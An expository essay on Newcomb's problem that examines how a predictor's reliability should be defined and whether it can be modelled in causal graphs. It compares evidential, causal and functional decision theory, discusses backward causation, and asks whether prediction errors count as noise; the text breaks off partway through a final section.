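# Imperfect predictors in decision theory: can reliability be modelled as causal influence?

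## What is Newcomb's problem, and what does a predictor's reliability measure?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. In most textbook cases, the uncertainty is about dice, weather or markets, and nobody predicts the agent's choice. A smaller group of cases adds a predictor, a person or system that forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast. A good predictor is usually right, so its actions correlate with the agent's choices, much as they would if the choices had caused them. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent may treat this correlation like ordinary cause and effect when deciding what to do. The disagreement grew out of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

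In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor with a good record has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left that box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except the forecast.

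The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960 but never published it, according to *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010). The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), and published it in 1969.

### The two arguments

Nozick's paper set two respectable principles of choice against each other. The first is to maximize expected utility, which means weighting each payoff by its probability given the act and choosing the act with the higher total. The predictor almost certainly foresaw the agent's choice, so an agent who one-boxes will almost certainly get $1 million, and one who two-boxes will almost certainly get only $1,000. By this principle, the agent should one-box.

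The other principle is dominance. The predictor has finished its work, and the million is either in the box or it isn't.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing (opaque box full) | Predictor expected two-boxing (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Whichever column is the true one, two-boxing pays $1,000 more. So the agent should two-box.

Readers of *Scientific American* disagreed about this when Martin Gardner presented the puzzle there in 1973. The next year, Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* reported what Nozick found when he read their letters. Of the first 148 correspondents who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one-boxing and 37 favoured two-boxing. The other 22 proposed some form of cheating or rejected the set-up as impossible or inconsistent.

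Nozick also printed the same four payoffs in a table with the columns "he predicts correctly" and "he predicts incorrectly". One-boxing pays more if the prediction is correct ($1,000,000 against $1,000), and two-boxing pays more if it is incorrect ($1,001,000 against nothing). Neither act dominates in this table, so dominance depends on how one describes the possible states of the world. Anyone who relies on it therefore needs to explain which description to use.

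One candidate is to apply dominance only where the probability of each state is the same whichever act the agent performs. That would rule dominance out in Newcomb's problem, since the box is probably full if the agent one-boxes and probably empty if it doesn't. Nozick formulated this rule himself but gave it up because of a case like this. A man knows that his father is one of two people. One died in his thirties of a hereditary disease, and the gene for the disease also brings a scholarly bent. The other did not have the gene. The son would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" for the son to choose baseball on the grounds that choosing scholarship would be evidence that he carries the gene. The son's choice should affect his beliefs about which man is his father, but it has no effect on which man that is.

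Nozick concluded that dominance fails only where the act *influences* the state. He also cautioned against treating the gene case as a proof about the boxes. Anyone who uses a clear case as a parallel to a difficult one must explain why the difficult one is less clear, and that explanation must not be a reason for deciding the two cases differently.

### Causal graphs, conditioning and intervention

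Causal graphs make the difference between evidence and influence precise. A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) explains these graphs with a stock example about smoking. In its simplest version, set in an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a genetic lesion makes people more inclined to smoke and also gives them cancer. The graph has one arrow from the lesion to smoking and one from the lesion to cancer, with no arrow between smoking and cancer. Smoking and cancer go together because the lesion is their common cause, although neither affects the other.

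Behind each variable in the graph stands an equation:

Smoking := f(Lesion, ε₁)

Cancer := g(Lesion, ε₂)

The sign ":=" shows that causation runs from right to left, so the equation cannot be reversed as it could be in ordinary algebra. Each ε is an error term, or noise. Sjölander remarks that the word "error" is slightly misleading, because nothing need have gone wrong. The term ε₁ stands for every influence on whether a person smokes except the lesion, such as upbringing or the price of tobacco.

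The model assumes that the error terms are statistically independent. If stress made people both smoke more and fall ill more often, it would be part of both ε₁ and ε₂, and the assumption would fail. The remedy is to remove stress from the error terms and add it to the graph as a common cause. Treating a predictor's mistakes as noise requires the same independence assumption.

An example with invented numbers shows what the graph is for. Suppose half of all people carry the lesion, 90% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers smoke, and 99% of carriers and 1% of non-carriers develop cancer. *Conditioning* on smoking means looking only at the people who smoke. Nine in ten of them are carriers, so their cancer rate is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 89.2%. The rate among non-smokers is 10.8%. A life insurer could use these rates to estimate a person's cancer risk from whether they smoke.

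To *intervene* on smoking is to set it from outside, as if someone made the whole population smoke regardless of genes. In the model, the intervention replaces the equation for smoking with "yes", which removes the arrow from lesion to smoking. Half the population still carries the lesion, so the cancer rate is 50% whether the intervention makes everyone smoke or makes everyone abstain. Smoking therefore has no effect on cancer in this model, although it is strong evidence of it. Statisticians write the probability of cancer among people who smoke as P(cancer | smoking), and the probability when everyone is made to smoke as P(cancer | do(smoking)), using an operator introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

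### Three decision theories

Under the main theories in this debate, an agent should maximise expected utility. The theories differ in which probabilities the agent should use when it supposes that it performs an act. U denotes utility, A the act performed and E the expected value.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) conditions on the act. The agent should choose the act *a* that maximises

E(U | A = a),

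which amounts to choosing the act whose performance would be the best news. The underlying idea, preference as conditional expected utility, comes from Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* of 1965. Jeffrey's later chapter *Decision* returns to it to deal with Newcomb problems, which he describes as problems in which the agent sees its acts "as mere symptoms" of conditions it would like to promote or prevent.

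Causal decision theory (CDT) intervenes on the act. The agent should choose the act that maximises

E(U | do(A = a)),

so that a correlation counts only if the act produces it.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed a third theory under that name (FDT). It intervenes one step further back, on the output of the agent's decision rule, the procedure that maps a situation to a choice. With F for that output, the agent should choose the act that maximises

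E(U | do(F = a)).

The change matters whenever the same rule is computed in more than one place. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but a person who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows the same number. When an FDT agent imagines its rule giving a different answer, it also imagines a different answer everywhere else the rule has been computed, including inside the predictor.

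In the smoking case, an agent that enjoys smoking and follows plain EDT abstains, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion that causes cancer. Some refined versions of EDT permit it to smoke. The CDT agent smokes. The FDT agent also smokes, because the lesion does not compute the agent's decision rule.

Now for the boxes. Let R be the probability that the prediction is correct given the choice that the agent actually makes, and let R be the same for both choices. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, gives the standard EDT calculation:

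Value of one-boxing = R × $1,000,000 + (1 − R) × $0

Value of two-boxing = R × $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,001,000

At R = 0.9, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. One-boxing is worth more when 1,000,000R > 1,001,000 − 1,000,000R, or R > 0.5005. An EDT agent will therefore one-box even if the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two prizes. Neal notes that it rises to just 0.55 when the sure prize is one tenth the size of the big one.

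The CDT calculation does not include R. Intervening on the choice does not change *p*, the agent's probability that the opaque box is full, because the predictor has already acted.

Value of one-boxing = p × $1,000,000

Value of two-boxing = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

The second line exceeds the first by exactly $1,000 whatever *p* is, so a CDT agent two-boxes at every level of reliability. This assumes a causal graph with no arrow from choice to prediction, which some writers reject.

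Yudkowsky and Soares apply FDT to a predictor that is right 99% of the time. In their graph, the output of the decision rule has arrows to both the act and the prediction. If the output is "one-box", the opaque box is full with probability 0.99 and the expected payoff is $990,000. If the output is "two-box", the expected payoff is $11,000. EDT would give the same figures by a different method. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how to work out from observation and experiment which things depend on a decision rule in this way, although Pearl's methods do this for ordinary causes. An FDT agent therefore has to be given the graph.

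### Three things called reliability

People who call the predictor "99% reliable" may mean any of three quantities, and the EDT calculation is sound for only some of them.

The loosest measure of reliability is the overall success rate, the share of all predictions that are right. Neal reports that Levi (1975), in *Newcomb's many problems*, pointed out how little this guarantees. Suppose that 99 people in every 100 two-box. A predictor that forecasts two-boxing for everybody, without examining anyone, is right 99% of the time but wrong about every one-boxer. All its opaque boxes are empty, so one-boxers get nothing and two-boxers get $1,000, and an EDT agent who understood the arrangement would take both boxes. Likewise, among the 126 correspondents in Gardner's column who picked a side, a blanket forecast of one-boxing would have been right 71% of the time and would never have identified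 a two-boxer.

Levi took this to show that the problem, as usually told, has no determinate answer. Neal replies that "reliable" is naturally read as a claim about the predictor's skill, which requires a high success rate among one-boxers and among two-boxers separately. This success rate is the quantity R in the calculation above, though it need not be equal for the two groups. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, showed that EDT recommends one-boxing only if the average of the two rates exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. For prizes of a thousand and a million, that threshold is again .5005. The blanket predictor's 99% record gives an EDT agent no reason to one-box, because it scores 0 on one-boxers and 1 on two-boxers, for an average of 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

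Lewis, however, defined his rates as the agent's own degrees of belief that the process will predict correctly, given that the agent takes the thousand and given that the agent declines it, rather than as observed frequencies. An agent deciding about the boxes has to use its own probabilities, conditional on everything it knows, and these can differ from the predictor's public record even when that record is accurate for each choice.

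Neal illustrates the difference with a game-show story by Viger, Hefer and Viger. An oracle named Cassandra has a 99% success rate. One contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, and that is all Cassandra has asked her about. The student also knows that nearly all philosophy graduate students two-box, so she can work out before choosing that her opaque box is empty. Her probability that the prediction is correct *if she one-boxes* is close to zero, despite Cassandra's record with the general public.

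In another of Neal's examples, participants choose at random, half of them one-boxing with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor identifies each person's group perfectly and forecasts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second. Of the people who end up one-boxing, 80% come from the first group, so the predictor forecasts 80% of one-boxers correctly and, by symmetry, 80% of two-boxers. An outside observer would report R = 0.8 for both choices. But a member of the first group who knows her own plan knows that the predictor has forecast one-boxing, so the prediction is certain to be correct if she takes one box and wrong if she takes two. She therefore expects $1,000,000 from one-boxing and $1,001,000 from two-boxing, and even an EDT agent in her position would take both boxes.

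To exclude such cases, Neal requires that in a genuine Newcomb problem nothing the agent knows while deliberating should rationally change its probability that the prediction is correct, given the choice it makes. This covers private facts, such as having hated a course in decision theory, the agent's awareness of which way it is leaning, and whatever it knows about the predictor's method. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, similarly stipulates that nobody facing the problem has evidence that sets him apart in a relevant way from the others who face it. If the condition holds, the agent may put the observed R into the EDT formula. Otherwise, the formula needs the agent's own probability that the prediction is correct, and the predictor's success rate may be a poor estimate of it.

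The condition is easier to believe when R is very high. If the predictor is 90% reliable, a participant might reasonably suspect that she is in the unusual 10% of people it gets wrong. If it is 99.99% reliable, it is harder, as Neal says, for her to believe she is in a special 0.01%.

Nozick thought the problem arises only when R is close to 1. In a remark that Neal quotes, he presumed that if the probability of a correct prediction were only 0.6, "each of us" would take both boxes. Neal himself favours two-boxing wherever the predictor works by ordinary statistical means, but he thinks many people would still take one box at 0.6. The letters to Gardner partly support Neal. Many of the one-boxers had calculated the expected values and said they would take only the opaque box at any probability of .5005 or more. At 0.6, the expected values are $600,000 for one box and $401,000 for both. The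 letter writers were hardly a random sample and had no money at stake, but their answers are enough to refute Nozick's claim about "each of us".

Lewis did not think the popularity of either choice mattered, and he two-boxed however reliable the process might be. He held that the two conceptions of rationality recommend different choices once the agent's average estimate of reliability passes the threshold, even if the predictor does "little better than chance". Much of the later literature sets R at 0.9 or 0.95. If Nozick was right, only a nearly infallible predictor creates a real conflict, and such predictors exist only in science fiction. Lewis and Neal think a modest statistical edge is enough, and Neal argues that an experimenter with enough money and few ethical scruples could stage the problem with current methods.

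## Does the prediction cause the choice, the choice the prediction, or neither?

A CDT agent two-boxes at every value of R because its causal graph has no arrow from the choice to the prediction. If the graph had that arrow, the agent would one-box. A record of 99 correct forecasts in 100 shows that the prediction and the choice are connected, but not in which direction, so it doesn't settle which graph is right.

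### Three graphs for one record

Suppose that half of all agents one-box and that R is 0.99. Then out of 1,000 agents, 495 one-box as predicted, 495 two-box as predicted, 5 one-box after being predicted to two-box, and 5 two-box after being predicted to one-box. At least three causal graphs can produce exactly these numbers.

One graph has an arrow from the prediction to the choice. The predictor tosses a coin to pick half the agents and forecasts one-boxing for them. The forecast acts on the agents like a hypnotist's suggestion, and 99% of them obey it.

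Reversing the arrow gives a graph in which the choice affects the prediction. Half the agents one-box for reasons that don't depend on the prediction, and each choice then determines the prediction, with a 1% chance of error. For now, this ignores that the prediction comes before the choice.

It is also possible that neither affects the other. Half the agents have a disposition to one-box and half have a disposition to two-box. The disposition is a common cause, with one arrow to the choice and another to the prediction. Each arrow has the same small probability *e* of miscopying the disposition, and the two errors are independent. The prediction is correct if both copies are right or both are wrong, so

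(1 − e)² + e² = 0.99,

which gives e ≈ 0.5025%. That is slightly more than half of 1%, because two miscopies cancel out and count as a success for the predictor.

An EDT agent needs only the counts, so it expects $990,000 from one-boxing and $11,000 from two-boxing under all three graphs. A CDT agent has to intervene on the choice. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, requires this intervention to be causally independent of the choice's usual causes. Here is what happens if someone sets the choice in this way, or sets the prediction instead.

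| Arrow in the graph | Chance of a full box when the choice is set to one-boxing / two-boxing | Value of one-boxing / two-boxing | Chance of one-boxing when the prediction is set to one-boxing / two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction → choice | 50% / 50% | $500,000 / $501,000 | 99% / 1% |
| Choice → prediction | 99% / 1% | $990,000 / $11,000 | 50% / 50% |
| Common cause of both | 50% / 50% | $500,000 / $501,000 | 50% / 50% |

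The CDT agent one-boxes only if the choice affects the prediction. Watching more games would not show whether it does, since all three graphs imply the same counts, but an experiment could tell the graphs apart. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, describe the kind of trial a CDT agent would want. An experimenter finds similar agents facing the same problem, randomly assigns each an act and records the payoffs. The assignments have to come from outside the system so that the predictor cannot foresee them. If it could foresee the experimenter's coin flips, they would become a new common cause of the act and the prediction, and the choice would appear to affect the contents of the box even if it did not.

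So a reliability of 0.99 is compatible with all three graphs. Choosing between them requires knowing more about how the predictor works, or taking a view on what an arrow means.

### When the agent can see the prediction

In the ordinary version of the problem, the prediction does not influence the choice. The agent can't see the prediction or its effect on the opaque box, so a different prediction would not change anything the agent perceives. MacDermott and colleagues also reject a causal arrow from choice to prediction. Their simplest diagram of the problem includes an arrow in that direction, but the diagram is a Bayesian network, in which an arrow means only that the probabilities of one variable depend on the value of another.

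The answer changes if both boxes are transparent. In this version, the predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind *on seeing the million*. The agent sees what is in both boxes before choosing, so the graph has a real causal arrow from prediction to choice.

Suppose an agent takes one box if it sees the million and both boxes if it doesn't. The prediction affects this agent's choice, because a different prediction would have changed what it saw and therefore what it did. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the agent expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, or $990,010. A CDT agent takes both boxes whatever it sees and expects only $11,000. Its graph also has an arrow from prediction to choice, but the prediction makes no difference to what it does.

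The arrow also doesn't explain why the predictor is reliable. Before the agent saw anything, the predictor had to work out how the agent would respond to a full box. To do that, it needed to know about the agent's decision rule, which the agent's later observation couldn't help it learn.

### The case for backward causation

If the choice caused the prediction, the causation would run backward in time. Nozick said he would not consider such influence, and most later writers have followed him. If it existed, CDT would agree with EDT that the agent should one-box.

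Backward causation is less absurd than it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001) distinguishes changing the past from influencing it. Someone can believe in backward causation without believing that a full box empties as the agent reaches for the $1,000. An ordinary cause helps to make the future what it will be without replacing one future with another, and a backward cause would likewise help to make the past what it was.

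The best-known objection to the view that the choice causes the prediction is the bilking argument, which Max Black published in 1956. If a later event is said to cause an earlier one, someone could wait until the earlier event has happened and then try to prevent the later one. If they succeed, the later event did not cause the earlier one. In Newcomb's problem, someone could look at the prediction and then make the agent do the opposite. Some defenders of backward causation reply that interfering on some occasions shows only that there was no backward causation on those occasions. Another reply is that if the causation were real, every attempt to interfere would fail.

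Schmidt (1998), in *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation*, describes a universe with deterministic, classical physics in which nobody can interfere. The predictors are "dwarfs", many orders of magnitude smaller than the particles of the human body. They measure those particles so precisely that they can forecast human behaviour up to 24 hours ahead, much as astronomers forecast the motion of planets. They write either £1,000,000 or £0 on a cheque too small for any human instrument to detect, and put it in the second box a day before the player must decide. The dwarfs can't warn the player or alter the choice after predicting it, because their tiny pushes take 24 hours and one minute to have a visible effect.

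Schmidt argues that people who lived with this game would say that the player's choice influenced the cheque. Leaving the £1,000 is a means of getting the million, and a means is normally a cause of its end. People would also hold the player responsible. In a variant where robots kill a dwarf whenever they predict that the player will take the £1,000, he thinks a player who knew this and took the money anyway would go to prison for life.

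He concedes that no matter or energy travels into the past and that the earlier arrangement of particles is a common cause of the choice and the cheque. But he replies that in a deterministic world the state of the universe at an early time is a common cause of any two later events, so if a common cause ruled out causation between them, nothing would cause anything. He concludes that whether there is backward causation depends on one's purposes. A dwarf technician would describe the particles and leave out the player's reasons, whereas human beings would explain the forecast by the player's greed and call this causation.

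The reply about common causes is correct but doesn't settle whether the choice causes the prediction. In a causal graph, two effects of a common cause may or may not have an arrow between them, and we find out by setting one from outside and seeing whether the other changes. A coin toss is enough to test a light switch this way, but not the player's choice in Schmidt's world, because the dwarfs forecast the coin as well and the cheque will match whatever act it selects. No human experimenter could therefore distinguish a backward cause from a common cause, so it is easy to see why the players would talk of influence. But if something outside the dwarfs' physics moved the player's hand at the last second, the amount on the cheque would stay the same, so the choice does not cause the prediction by the interventionist standard. The murder trial doesn't change this, since, as Schmidt acknowledges,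 one could hold the player responsible for the death without saying that he caused it.

Neal likewise sees no backward causation in the story "in what I take to be the ordinary sense". He also objects to giving the player only one minute to decide. He thinks it should be easy to allow more time, but that if the argument does depend on so short a limit, the paper refutes itself, because it clearly took more than a minute to write.

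Other defenders appeal to physics. A columnist in the New Statesman (2025), who had assumed that causes must precede their effects, reconsidered after talking to the philosopher Huw Price. The columnist argues that quantum mechanics requires backward causation, or is at least compatible with it, and that the paradox dissolves if the past can be affected. Even if that is right about particles, it doesn't follow that picking up a box affects yesterday's forecast. The predictor in Nozick's story works by studying people, and a good study of people would predict their choices without backward causation.

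### What is the word "cause" for?

Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, offer a deeper argument that needs no special physics. In an example they take from Michael Dummett, a man discovers that if he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it never contains a bill. He keeps this up for months and finds no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought in 1954 that it would be rational to go on saying it. Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence for each "Click!", which turns the example into a Newcomb problem, because the man now saves tuppence by keeping quiet, whatever is in the envelope.

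If saying "Click!" causes the envelope to have no bill in it, CDT tells him to pay. A causal decision theorist who disagrees has to explain why this isn't causation, and Price and Liu think any reply will get her into difficulty. She might say that causes never come later than their effects. But then she has to explain why a rational person should care about causes, so defined, when the people who pay the tuppence are the ones without bills. Or she might say that A causes B if and only if doing A is a rational way to bring about B. That would explain why causes matter to action, but she would have to settle what is rational before she knew the causal facts, so she could no longer use those facts to show that paying is irrational.

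A two-boxer can't settle the dispute by appealing to what *would* have happened. She says that a one-boxer who found the million would have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, but the one-boxer can reply that the predictor would then have left the box empty. David Lewis's method for evaluating such statements supports the two-boxer by holding history fixed up to the time of the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this creates a problem for any attempt to describe backward causation, whose possibility is the point in dispute.

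Price and Liu don't count every correlation as a cause. In the smoking case, people who give up smoking "to lower their probability of getting cancer" get it just as often as other carriers and also lose the pleasure of smoking. We can see that their strategy fails without first settling any disputed causal facts. One-boxers do get rich, so the dispute remains open in their case.

This position is appealing partly because of a comparison with probability. Lewis said that nobody should call a feature of the world "chance" without showing how knowledge of it could constrain rational belief. Price and Liu similarly demand that anyone who calls a relation causal show how knowledge of it could constrain rational action. In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2012) had already argued that choices guided by chance can conflict with choices guided by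 other evidence, much as causal and evidential decision theory conflict in Newcomb's problem.

A causal decision theorist could answer that the arrows represent the result of an intervention, whatever the order in time. Price and Liu expect that they could challenge any such criterion in the same way, by asking why the result of an outside assignment should guide an agent whose choice nobody is assigning. I find this the most serious question about the arrow from choice to prediction, though it concerns the agent more than the predictor. The contents of the box are independent of the choice if deliberation resembles an outside intervention, but not if it follows from a character that the predictor has already examined.

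### A decision that precedes the prediction

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues for one-boxing without backward causation. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, and he still counts himself a causal decision theorist. He separates the decision, a state of mind that ends in an intention, from the act of taking one box or two. Most graphs combine the two in one node.

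Spohn introduces the distinction with the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers an agent $10,000 if, by midnight, the agent intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of misery and no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks the intention at midnight, and the money doesn't depend on whether the agent drinks. An agent who leaves the decision until noon will have no reason to drink, and an agent who foresees this can't intend to. Spohn replies that the scientist asked for a decision *before midnight*. That decision has two effects, the scanner's reading and the drinking, and an agent who takes both into account will decide to drink. For Spohn, being decided includes refusing to reconsider at noon.

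Spohn treats the boxes in the same way. The decision comes first, with one arrow to the prediction and another to the act. Every arrow runs forward in time, and deciding to one-box has the better effects. Deleting the decision to simplify the graph leaves the act and the prediction correlated, and Spohn records this with an arrow from the act to the prediction. He calls it a "shadow arrow" because it reflects only their common cause, the deleted decision.

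Not every common cause of the prediction and the act justifies one-boxing. Ellery Eells had earlier proposed a graph in which an unknown factor affects both the prediction and the agent's decision, and the decision produces the act. An agent who knows its own decision then learns nothing more about the unknown factor from the act, so Eells concluded that it should two-box. Spohn instead makes the decision itself the common cause. He compares two smokers. One has a gene that causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, and may as well smoke. For the other, the desire itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking, so a rational person would avoid having the desire.

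Many agents first hear about the boxes after the predictor has filled them, so it is hard to see how they could already have decided. Spohn suggests that they were committed all along and discover this by deliberating, much as people have long believed that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. Neal objects that a person can reconsider an old view and reach a quite different conclusion, and his version of the problem gives participants ample time to do so after the boxes are filled. His objection holds for anyone whose mind is still open at that point. Such a person has no earlier decision for the predictor to detect, only habits and traits that make one decision more likely than another. Spohn's graph fits people who had already decided, but it is doubtful that most participants had.

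### Adding the decision rule to the graph

An agent may have a decision rule before it has made a decision, as a program does before it runs. The forum post *Decision theory* lists three places where an agent could intervene when it imagines its options: its act, the physical machinery that produces the act, and the output of the algorithm that the machinery computes. In the common-cause graph with R = 0.99, the place of intervention changes which option is better. Setting the act makes one-boxing worth $1,000 less than two-boxing, while setting the disposition behind the act makes one-boxing worth about $995,000 and two-boxing about $6,000.

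MacDermott and colleagues use *mechanised causal graphs* to put the act and the rule in the same diagram. Building one for Newcomb's problem takes three steps.

1. Draw the ordinary variables: the act A, the prediction P and the payoff U. The payoff depends on the other two, so arrows run from A to U and from P to U.
2. Give each variable a second node, its mechanism, which sets how the variable behaves given its other causes. A tilde marks these nodes. The mechanism Ã is the agent's decision rule, and P̃ is the way the predictor arrives at its forecast.
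3. Connect the mechanisms. An arrow from Ã to P̃ represents the fact that the forecast depends on what the agent's rule is.

The act (A) and the prediction (P) now correlate because the decision rule (Ã) influences A directly and P through P̃. The graph has no arrow between A and P, and it doesn't require a separate node for the agent's "predisposition".

The three decision theories use the formulas given earlier, with two changes. EDT and CDT also condition on O, what the agent observes before it acts, so their formulas become E(U | A = a, O = o) and E(U | do(A = a), O = o) respectively. FDT intervenes on the rule instead of its output, so its formula becomes E(U | do(Ã = ã)).

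For an EDT agent, the act is evidence about the rule, and the rule is evidence about the prediction. CDT's intervention removes the arrow from Ã to A, so the act is no longer evidence about the rule or the prediction. FDT's intervention changes both the act and the prediction.

When the boxes are transparent, EDT and CDT agents condition on the million they can see. Their act then gives them no further evidence about the prediction, so both take the extra $1,000. An FDT agent evaluates whole rules without conditioning on what it sees, a property that MacDermott and colleagues call updatelessness, and it leaves the $1,000 behind. Their graph also avoids a loop because the arrow to the prediction starts from the agent's rule, not its act. If the act affected a prediction the agent could see, each would depend on the other, and the agent might defy the forecast.

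CDT also has an updateless version, which intervenes on the agent's rule but uses only ordinary physical causation. It one-boxes whether the boxes are opaque or transparent. One can therefore deny that the act ever causes the prediction, accept no unusual kind of causation and still one-box, provided the agent chooses its rule. Many causal decision theorists refuse to treat the rule as what the agent chooses. Yudkowsky and Soares note that some of them would have an agent bind itself to one-boxing before the prediction but take both boxes if it arrives unbound. On this view, the agent in front of the boxes controls only its act and can't change the rule it had when the prediction was made.

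### Logical dependence without a physical arrow

Separating FDT from updateless CDT requires a case where the agent's rule has no physical influence on the other party. MacDermott and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma against a twin. Each player cooperates or defects. Defecting is better for each player whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The players run identical source code and cannot communicate.

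| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| CDT | two-box | two-box | defect |
| Updateless CDT | one-box | one-box | defect |
| FDT | one-box | one-box | cooperate |

In a graph of physical causes, the shared source code is a common cause of the two players' rules. Changing how the code compiles on one machine doesn't affect the other, so an updateless CDT agent defects. An FDT agent instead imagines the code compiling differently *wherever it runs*. Its graph has an arrow from its own rule to its twin's, even though no signal passes between them.

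Yudkowsky and Soares call this link subjunctive dependence, and it also holds between their two calculators. Physical causation is a special case of it. If a scribe in Paris writes down what a calculator displays, her note depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. If the Paris calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours do not depend on each other, because buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the one in Tokyo. Two calculators at opposite ends of the universe, one built by humans and the other by aliens, might give the same sum with no shared history to serve as a common cause. A mistake by a predictor, like a cosmic ray striking a calculator, weakens the dependence but does not remove it.

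With Newcomb's predictor, the physical and logical arrows often coincide. If the predictor scans the agent's brain, the machinery that implements the agent's decision rule physically influences the prediction, so a physical graph is enough to justify one-boxing for an agent that chooses its rule. The logical arrow is needed only when the agent has had no physical influence on the predictor's model of it.

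FDT also requires supposing that a function returns something other than its actual output. A physical intervention describes something that could happen, such as an engineer installing different software. But if a function returns "one-box" for a given input, it does so of logical necessity, and supposing otherwise is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the lack of a good theory of such suppositions the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT, though they regard this as a technical problem and note that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. For updateless CDT, an experimenter could in principle assign decision rules to agents at random and record what happens, which would supply evidence of a kind FDT still lacks. MacDermott and colleagues suggest an updateless version of EDT as a substitute for FDT,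 since it needs only observed correlations between rules and outcomes. They expect the two to differ only in problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion problem.

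## Can the predictor's mistakes be represented as noise in a causal graph?

The common-cause graph gave each of its arrows a small, independent chance of error, without asking where a predictor's errors come from. An equation for the prediction makes that assumption easier to examine:

Prediction := f(Reading, ε)

The reading is whatever the predictor finds out about the agent, and ε is the error term. In the simplest case, the reading is the choice that the agent's decision rule produces, and ε is either 0 or 1. The predictor forecasts that choice when ε is 0 and the opposite when ε is 1. If ε is 1 in 1% of cases and agents always act on their rules, R is 0.99.

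In Sjölander's graph of Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on the agent's decision theory and on other factors, such as age, sex and education, which also influence what decision theory the agent has. Suppose education makes people more likely to two-box and the predictor takes it into account, but the graph omits it. Education then becomes part of the noise term ε, which is no longer independent of the decision rule. As with stress in the smoking example, the remedy is to add education to the graph as a common cause.

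To count as ordinary noise, the error term ε must be independent of the agent's decision rule, so that the predictor would misread a different rule just as often. A predictor that always forecasts two-boxing fails this test, because it is wrong about every one-boxer and no two-boxers. ε must also be independent of the choice, so that for an agent with a given rule, the act is not evidence of whether the predictor misread the rule. Finally, ε must be independent of everything else the agent knows while deliberating, as Neal's condition requires.

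An FDT agent imagines changing its rule, so it needs the error rate to stay the same when the rule changes. An EDT agent conditions on its act and on everything it knows, so it needs the error to be independent of both. Neither agent can use the predictor's published R if it has private evidence that the predictor misreads agents like it. A CDT agent two-boxes whatever the errors are like.

### Why the error belongs to the reading of the rule

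R describes choices that agents make in the ordinary way. Attaching the error to the choice, so that the prediction matches the choice 99% of the time, may seem simpler, but it can fail when the choice is made in another way. If an experimenter tosses a coin after the forecast and sets the choice by the result, even a predictor with an R of 0.99 will be right only half the time.

Transparent boxes cause a further problem. MacDermott and colleagues consider a version where the predictor fills the second box if and only if it expects the agent to one-box. Suppose the agent's rule is to one-box only if the million is missing. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, the agent sees the million and takes both boxes. If it forecasts two-boxing, the agent sees an empty box and takes only that. The prediction is wrong either way, so one can't consistently stipulate that it matches this agent's choice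 99% of the time. One can still stipulate, without contradiction, any probability of each prediction given the agent's *rule* and any probability of each choice given the prediction.

*What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* finds an inconsistency even with an opaque box. The argument for one-boxing fixes the probability of each prediction given each choice, while the argument for two-boxing assumes that prediction and choice are independent. These assumptions conflict. If the box is full with probability q whatever the agent does, the prediction is right with probability q for one-boxers and 1 − q for two-boxers, so the rates average one half. Wolpert and Benford conclude that the problem has two incompatible interpretations and that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant.

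Neal objects that the second interpretation leaves out the predictor's skill, which is the point of the story. He adds that a prediction can depend on the choice statistically but not causally, as in the common-cause graph, and the case for two-boxing requires only causal independence.

### A flipped reading and a tossed coin

Suppose the predictor always reads the agent's rule correctly, but a random fault then reverses 1% of its forecasts. If the fault is independent of the agent and the agent cannot detect it, the errors are ordinary noise.

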